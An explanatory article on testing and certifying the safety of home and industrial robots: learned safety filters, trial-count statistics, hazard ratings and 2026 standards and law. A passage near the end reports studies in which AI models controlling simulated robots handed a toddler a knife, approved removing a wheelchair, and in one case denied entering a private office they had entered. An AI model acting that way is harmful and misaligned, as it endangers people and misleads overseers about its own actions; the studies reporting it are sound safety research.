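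They then simulated a robot arm lifting a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded sequence, the classifier first detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value network had already classified the scene as doomed at step 14, as the blocks began to tip.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
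|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

SQRL, an earlier method, estimates the risk of a future failure and blocks actions above a chosen risk. Tightening its threshold prevented few additional topples and stopped the robot from finishing most of its attempts. The latent filter prevented more topples and left no attempt unfinished, even though the main policy had already been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. However, each row covers only 50 runs, so the improvement over no filter is only eight fewer topples, from 18 to 10. The remaining rate of one topple in five attempts would still be far too high in a cupboard of glasses.

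### An open bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the robot spilled sweets, and labelled the visible spills by hand.

To train a policy that would reliably handle the bag unsafely, the researchers recorded demonstrations of a person using the robot to lift it by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. With the bag open and no filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, the robot spilled in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single sweet in three of them and 24% of the contents in the fourth.

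A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. This suggests that the filter did not interfere with a policy that was already safe. When a person controlled the robot, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag but only slowed side-to-side movements. Writing a rule by hand to distinguish these movements would require a model of how the sweets slide inside the bag.

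The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's. These bags are stiffer and the sweets differ in weight, so the contents moved in ways the world model had not learned. With the classic M&M's, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. A similar problem could arise with a plastic tumbler that looks like a heavy glass but tips much more easily.

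Even in theory, therefore, such a filter can guarantee safety only within the learned model. If the world model wrongly predicts that a glass will stay upright, even a filter that works correctly can allow the action that knocks it over. Nakamura and colleagues add that their own system lacks even this limited formal guarantee, because the world model, the failure classifier and the value network can all contain errors.

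### Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous

A world model still makes a prediction when it has no relevant data, and that prediction can look normal. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of two dangerous areas. The world model predicted that a car entering that area would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A filter that used this prediction would let the car enter.

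Their version, UNISafe, trains several small networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree in situations like those in the training data and disagree in unfamiliar ones. UNISafe adds this disagreement, *u*, to the safety margin:

new margin = min( *l*, κ(ε − *u*) )

Here ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. When *u* exceeds ε, the margin becomes negative, so the filter treats an unfamiliar situation as a failure. The rule for *V* still applies, so the robot avoids both known failures and states that would inevitably lead to unfamiliar situations.

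The researchers set the threshold ε using recordings kept out of the training data. For tests with a Jenga tower, they used 30 recordings and chose ε so that, in at least 90% of new recordings of the same kind, at least 90% of the steps would count as familiar. This limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous situations the filter will miss.

In simulation, a robot had to remove the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. In a harder version, the blocks varied in size, weight and friction.

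| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| None, varied blocks | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Latent filter, varied blocks | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| UNISafe, varied blocks | 64% | 22% | 14% |

The ordinary latent filter barely helped when the blocks varied. With a different main policy and the standard blocks, it raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe reduced it to 15%. However, UNISafe's caution caused more attempts to run out of time with that second policy, 28% compared with 4% without a filter.

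For tests on a real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 recordings, including 90 collapses. They then replayed 50 sequences of movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of replays with the ordinary latent filter and 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can block harmful movements, but a filter that simply stopped the robot would also do well on this test. Better evidence that UNISafe allows useful work comes from a demonstration in which a person removed a block by remote control with the filter on.

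The tower always had the same arrangement, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could not protect a very different one. But the filter can detect that a scene is unfamiliar. If even the backup policy's action leads to too much disagreement, the robot stops and waits for a person. The filter kept working when the target block changed colour, and it stopped the robot after larger changes to the scene.

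### Safety rules in ordinary language

Most learned filters enforce one fixed rule, but an owner might want the robot to avoid the wine glasses today and a birthday cake tomorrow. Training a new filter for each rule would be impractical. Adding the rule to the policy's instruction may not work either, since vision-language-action models can fail to follow safety instructions that differ from those in their training data.

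In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single reachability filter that takes the rule as text, such as "avoid the milk box". The value it calculates for an action depends on both the scene and the rule. They tested it in 50 simulated scenes per task with main policies that ignored the rule.

| Task and filter | Task success | Broke the rule |
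|---|---|---|
| Move a block, no filter | 100% | 76% |
| Move a block, filter using images | 40% | 46% |
| Move a block, filter using exact positions | 60% | 46% |
| Wipe a table, no filter | 62% | 84% |
| Wipe a table, filter using images | 6% | 72% |
| Wipe a table, filter using exact positions | 9% | 48% |

The filter reduced collisions but made the robot much worse at its tasks. Using exact object positions did not lower the collision rate in the block task, so better cameras alone would not solve the problem. The filter worked better on a task where the rule specified which coloured block to grasp next. Using images, the robot followed the order in 80% of scenes with three blocks and 64% with four, but it never completed the stack of four. Without a filter, it did not follow the order in any scene.

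The filter responded to the wording of the rule. When the main policy steered the arm towards an object in the block task, the arm touched the object 26% of the time if the rule named it and 74% of the time if the rule did not. With objects the filter had not trained on, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter could barely distinguish a new object it was supposed to protect from one the robot was free to touch.

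Training such a filter also requires a way to label failures. The researchers used distances from the simulator, which are not available for a rule such as "don't leave the bowl unstable". They tested whether vision-language models could label failures instead, using 250 images that showed a failure and 250 that did not. The most accurate of the 11 models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures, and two models detected none. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that these models could help label training data but are not reliable enough to define failure for a filter while the robot runs.

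### Small corrections to prevent drops

Reachability filters have to recognise when an action is about to make failure unavoidable. This is difficult when a robot is holding an object in its fingers, because a grasp that looks secure can slip after a barely visible change in finger motion. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler filter that can adjust every action slightly.

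Their robot hand has 16 joints and moves an object between its fingers into a series of requested positions. The filter adds a correction δ to the main policy's action, and its reward for each step is

reward = 1 / (1 + *w*|δ|² / 16)

The rewards stop when the hand drops the object, so the filter learns to keep the object in the hand while changing the policy's actions as little as possible. The weight *w* sets how strongly the reward discourages corrections, and an operator can change *w* without retraining. Training the filter takes about four hours, compared with about 30 for most of the main policies.

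Chuang and colleagues compared this filter with two kinds of reachability filter in simulated tests with a rubber duck. One switches to a backup action when it predicts a drop, and the other looks for a safe action close to the original.

| Filter | Requested positions reached | Drops per 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1 |
| Small corrections | 91.3% | 4.5 |
| Reachability, closest safe action | 82.0% | 4.8 |
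| Reachability, switch to backup | 79.3% | 8.2 |

The correcting filter prevented about as many drops as the better reachability filter and interfered much less with the task. This comparison covers only one object, and the reachability filters were sensitive to their settings, so it doesn't show that small corrections are better in general.

The tests on a real robot hand covered 4,800 requested positions with a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wine glass, at six wrist angles. When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, but the share of positions reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. At ten seconds per attempt, the hand would still drop an object about every 50 minutes with the filter on.

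When the robot had only a wrist camera, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46. Most of the remaining drops involved the wine glass, which the hand dropped 51 times in 300 attempts without the filter and 40 times with it. The camera-based policy's estimates of the glass's position were sometimes far off, which may explain why the filter helped so little with the glass.

The filter also helped when the arm swung the hand around quickly. The hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials, compared with 32 of 40 without the filter. In three trials with the lightbulb, however, the hand kept its grip but stopped following the instruction to turn the bulb.

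The filter did not help in longer tasks that differed from its training. The robot picked up a rubber duck and set it upright in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. It screwed in a lightbulb in 4 of 5 attempts without the filter and 3 of 5 with it. Chuang and colleagues could not determine why, but neither the policy nor the filter had been trained on picking objects up from a table or screwing a bulb into a socket. They also had to train a separate filter for each object and policy, which would be impractical for a cupboard full of different dishes.

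## Testing whether the robot is safe enough to deploy

With its filter on, the robot hand that Chuang and colleagues tested dropped 4 objects in 1,200 attempts. That might be good enough for harmless objects, but not for knives in a kitchen with a toddler. Before testing a robot for a particular job, somebody has to rate each hazard, decide how often it can be allowed to happen, and work out how many trials would show that the robot stays within that limit.

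### Rating the hazards

Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often people come within its reach, and how easily they could avoid it. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the parts of a control system that protect people, has two grades for each. An injury counts as slight if it normally heals and serious if it normally doesn't or could kill. Together, the grades determine how reliable the protection must be, on a scale of performance levels from "a" to "e", where "e" is the most reliable.

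Four hazards from the full cupboard might rate as follows.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Chance of avoiding it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glass breaks on the floor and cuts someone's foot | Slight | Frequent | Poor | c |
| Hot tea spills over an adult's hand during a handover | Serious | Occasional | Good | c |
| A knife in the gripper strikes a hand | Serious | Occasional | Poor | d |
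| A one-kilogram jar falls on a toddler's head | Serious | Frequent | Poor | e |

The ratings depend on the household. In a home without children, a falling jar is more likely to hit a foot than a head, and shoes make the injury milder. The ratings cover only injuries, so an owner who cares about the glasses needs a separate limit for breakages.

### Setting a tolerable rate

A performance level applies to a protective function, such as an automatic stop. For the robot's behaviour as a whole, engineers also need a tolerable rate for each kind of accident.

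A home robot that takes 30 objects a day from cupboards makes about 11,000 picks a year. If its owner will accept one broken glass a year, the breakage limit is one in about 11,000 picks. If the robot dropped objects as often as Amazon's Stow robot left items on the floor, it would drop more than 400 a year.

Suppose someone is nearby during a tenth of the picks, and one in 20 of the glasses that break while someone is nearby cuts somebody. That is one cut every 200 years in a single home, but 50 a year across 10,000 homes. An owner might accept that risk, but the manufacturer could not. For burns and head injuries, the limit would have to be hundreds or thousands of times lower.

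A robot with a success rate that sounds high can still fail far more often than such limits allow. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day if it acts as intended 99% of the time.

### How many trials it takes

If a robot fails with probability *p* on each pick, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect record rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

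(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Fifty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At a minute each, those runs take 500 hours, not counting the time to put the objects back. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so the test would then need about 47,000 runs.

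A robot also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on average once in 20,000 picks, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 picks without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it must average only about one failure in 285,000 picks. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a robot that is good enough.

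Engineers can run fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous scenes. Suppose one pick in 100 involves an object that is holding up something fragile, and these picks cause nearly all the breakages. An overall limit of one breakage in 10,000 picks then allows one breakage in 100 of these dangerous picks, which takes only 300 trials without a breakage to demonstrate. But the real breakage rate will be higher than the engineers estimate from these trials if such scenes are more common than they assumed, or if many breakages happen in other scenes.

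The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeating one scene many times breaks that assumption. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested AI models on 11 tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm. Each model attempted each version of a task ten times with the objects in the same positions, so *SayDo* calculates uncertainty from the 11 tasks rather than the 11,480 runs.

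Tests in homes have the same problem. Suppose a robot always topples glasses that stand on a certain kind of shelf liner, and one home in 200 has that liner. A test in 50 homes would miss this hazard 78% of the time, no matter how many picks the robot made in each home.

### Choosing scenes and scoring them

A test scene is useful only if the robot can either pass or fail it. *SafeStage* (2026) keeps a task only if the robot can complete it safely and if an obvious unsafe action would trigger the hazard. This rules out tasks like the one in RoboCasa-365 where every successful run broke a safety rule.

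*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) starts from documented household hazards and combines each with people, animals or objects it could harm. It pairs each dangerous scene with a harmless copy, such as one with a wooden spoon in place of a knife. The copy helps identify robots that avoid accidents only by refusing to move either object, which would make them useless.

The scoring rules also have to fit the task. Fan and colleagues normally penalise tilting a carried bottle, but not when the robot is putting it into a wine rack. They also measure how far the worst violation in each run exceeds its limit, which helps distinguish a slight nudge from a fall.

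Tests with thousands of runs need automatic scoring, which is sometimes wrong. For *SafeStage*, people judged 240 videos without seeing the software's results. The published accuracy figures imply that the software correctly flagged 160 of 162 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 7 of 78 safe ones. At that rate, a test with 30,000 safe runs would produce about 2,700 false alarms for people to check. The reviewers could also have missed brief contacts that are hard to see on video.

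Few laboratories can run tests of this size on real robots. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a project that plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots in 140 environments. At five minutes per trial, including resetting, that is enough for 120,000 trials, or four tests of 30,000. The organisers plan to publish recordings of every run, including failures. O’Shei argues that developers could use them to teach robots to recover from slips and drops.

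### Rare injuries and software updates

Evidence from robots already in use builds up quickly for common accidents and slowly for rare ones. A thousand home robots making 30 picks a day each would complete 30,000 picks daily. Showing that a severe injury happens less than once in 10 million picks would take 30 million picks without one, or almost three years of use.

Most companies would update the software long before then. Retraining can change a policy's behaviour in scenes that nobody meant to affect, so a clean record with the old version is only weak evidence about the new one. If the company released an update every month, each version would complete about 900,000 picks. Even a perfect record would rule out only rates above about 1 in 300,000.

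Homes also change, and a new baby or a set of taller glasses can make a tolerable accident rate unacceptable even if the robot stays the same. The company would also have to find out about accidents, and owners may not report a glass that nearly fell. Counting near misses would give earlier warning, but engineers would need some evidence of how often a near miss leads to an injury.

### What simulation adds

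A simulator can run millions of picks without breaking anything, and it can test situations too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a toddler standing next to a robot holding a knife. After a software update, engineers can replay the same 100,000 scenes with the old and new versions, then examine those in which the new version did worse.

However, running more simulations doesn't correct an error that all of them share. Suppose the simulator gives every shelf a friction coefficient of 0.4, and the robot pushes the drinking glass from the earlier tipping example at a height of 8 centimetres. The glass slides in every simulated run, but the same push would topple it on a real rubber liner, where friction is higher. A million simulated runs without a failure would therefore give a very precise estimate of the failure rate, but it would be too low for shelves with rubber liners.

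Simulation is better at finding failures than at showing how rare they are. Engineers can use it to search for dangerous scenes, then test a sample of the simulated scenes on the real robot, including some that the simulator classified as safe. If the results disagree, the simulated failure rate is not a sound basis for approving the robot.

### Safe answers and unsafe actions

A robot that never drops anything can still be dangerous if it brings someone an object that is unsafe for them. General-purpose AI models increasingly decide what robots bring and to whom, but developers have mostly tested the models' safety in text.

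*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those tests predict how the models behave when they control a robot. The lead researchers, who worked in Anthropic's Fellows programme, tested the company's five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded helpfully, honestly and harmlessly when the scenarios were written questions, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely.

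Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations of another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. An acceptance test should therefore use independent cameras and sensor records instead of relying on the robot's account.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and caution that the results do not reflect real-world rates. The results do not mean that a home robot running Haiku 5.5 would hand a toddler a knife three times in ten. They conclude that text-only tests can greatly overestimate how safely a model will control a robot.

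Alt found a similar gap, but not in every model. Across six models, the share of runs with a harmful action rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. In one task, the robot had to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space was a child's toy box. The models chose the toy box in 4 of 240 runs when they gave a single answer, but in 69 of 120 runs when they acted step by step.

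The overall increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. Claude Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in 11% to 31% of runs, with no clear trend from chat to robot control. The two GPT models acted unsafely in 10% or less. In Alt, the model's input always included the information that revealed the hazard, which may be why Claude Fable 5.2 did not get worse, unlike the Claude models in the Anthropic study.

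Poor understanding of the scene explains only some of these failures. In 55% of the unsafe runs with step-by-step control, the model had identified the hazard before it acted. In 32%, it never mentioned the hazard. Better cameras might help in those runs, but not when a model describes a danger correctly and takes the unsafe action anyway.

Tests with openly harmful instructions have also gone badly. In RoboHarm, a test on real two-armed robots, three AI systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials of dangerous tasks, according to Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026). Twenty of those refusals came from one model on a single task. Lindahl (2025) reports that models in another study overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Researchers at three universities consider current efforts to align AI with human values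 dangerously inadequate for robots, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

### What certification asks of a safety function

Popular AI argues that refusals are a weak safeguard and that the machine itself needs limits. Certification takes the same approach by concentrating on safety functions, the parts of a machine that people rely on to prevent injury, such as a stop that triggers when someone comes too close.

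The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required performance level d for these functions on industrial robots. At that level, a function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous use. A single fault must also not disable the function. The 2025 edition states its functional safety requirements more explicitly, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*.

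Engineers calculate a safety scanner's failure rate from the known reliability of its components, rather than running the scanner for a million hours. They duplicate important parts so that each can check the other. They also write down exactly what the software must do and test it against that description.

These methods don't work well for a neural network, which can misjudge an unfamiliar image even when all its components are working. Running two copies of the network doesn't help, because both would make the same mistake. It's also impossible to write a complete description of how a toddler might look from different angles, in different light or partly hidden behind a chair.

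The remaining option is testing, but by the rule of three, engineers would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days to reach that total, and the test might have to start again after the network was retrained or moved to a different kind of home. These demands are why a neural network rarely qualifies as a safety function. Most of the learned filters in the previous section would have the same problem.

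Manufacturers can let a neural network choose the robot arm's movements while a simpler certified system caps the arm's speed and force and stops it when a person comes too close. These limits, including those in ISO 10218 for contact with people, still apply if the network chooses the worst possible movement, and they stay the same when the manufacturer updates the network.

Independent limits on the arm protect people much less from falling objects. A certified stop can halt the arm but not a glass that is already tipping, and it may shake a heavy jar out of the gripper. Physical measures are more dependable. The owner can keep heavy objects on low shelves, fit a raised edge to each shelf, and keep knives and hot drinks out of the robot's reach. Where these are impractical, the argument that the robot is safe depends much more on trial counts.

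### Standards and law in late 2026

Humanoid robots in warehouses fall into a gap between standards. According to the ISO proposal for ISO 25785-1, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Where it applies | Dropped or disturbed objects |
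|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Current edition published in 2025 | Industrial robots | Covers keeping hold of the load |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Aims to cover all significant hazards, but excludes some dangerous loads |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition in use, revision at final draft | Service robots in homes and businesses | 2014 edition covers instability while carrying a load |
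| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machinery sold in the EU | Requires protection from falling or ejected objects |
| EU AI Act | High-risk technical duties no longer apply directly to machinery | AI systems in the EU | No specific rule |

None of these rules appears to set an acceptable rate for knocking over nearby objects or to specify a test in clutter, so a manufacturer has to deal with those hazards in its own risk assessment.

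A committee was reviewing the draft of ISO 25785-1 in mid-2026, and ISO does not appear to have published the standard since. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft does not cover household use or loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids. A second part will deal with particular applications, and rules for reaching into a crowded shelf would fit best there.

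The revision of ISO 13482 is closer to publication. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft in late 2024, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the new edition as awaiting final approval. The new edition includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people. ISO is also working on a standard for hazards common to industrial and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was still a working draft in April 2026.

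In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. The new regulation requires manufacturers to protect people from falling or ejected objects, and to design controls so that a machine does not drop what it is holding. A glass that the robot knocks off a shelf would probably count as a falling object. But the regulation excludes many electrical household appliances, so it is less clear how it applies to home robots.

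The regulation also requires an outside body to assess certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A manufacturer can generally avoid this assessment by using conventional controls for those functions, which is another reason to keep the neural network out of them.

The AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different part of the Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the Act and the Machinery Regulation. Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with workplace safety, says manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation so that AI requirements can apply to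 manufacturers through that law instead.

Industry welcomed the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that the change will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warned in May, when the deal was still provisional, that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments even before the relevant standards exist, and should keep up with current science and technology to limit their liability.

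On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one each for mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The consultation covers whether to develop the standards, so detailed requirements will take some time.

### Whether humanoids are ready to work without fences

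The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, counts safety standards, cost and the lack of a strong business case among the main obstacles to wider use of humanoids. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoids of all sizes for 2026.

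Some developers expect to move quickly. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that humanoids could start working without fences within 18 months, but that the standards for this are nowhere near ready. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, is more cautious about general use and expects robots to become part of daily life in five to ten years.

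Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies data for training AI, told Koetsier that humanoid developers are about a decade behind makers of self-driving cars in collecting and learning from failures. Cass wants companies to show how they find and correct failures, instead of asking customers to trust a polished video. iMerit would benefit if developers followed that advice, but the criticism of videos is sound, because a video usually shows only a few picks and the company chooses them.
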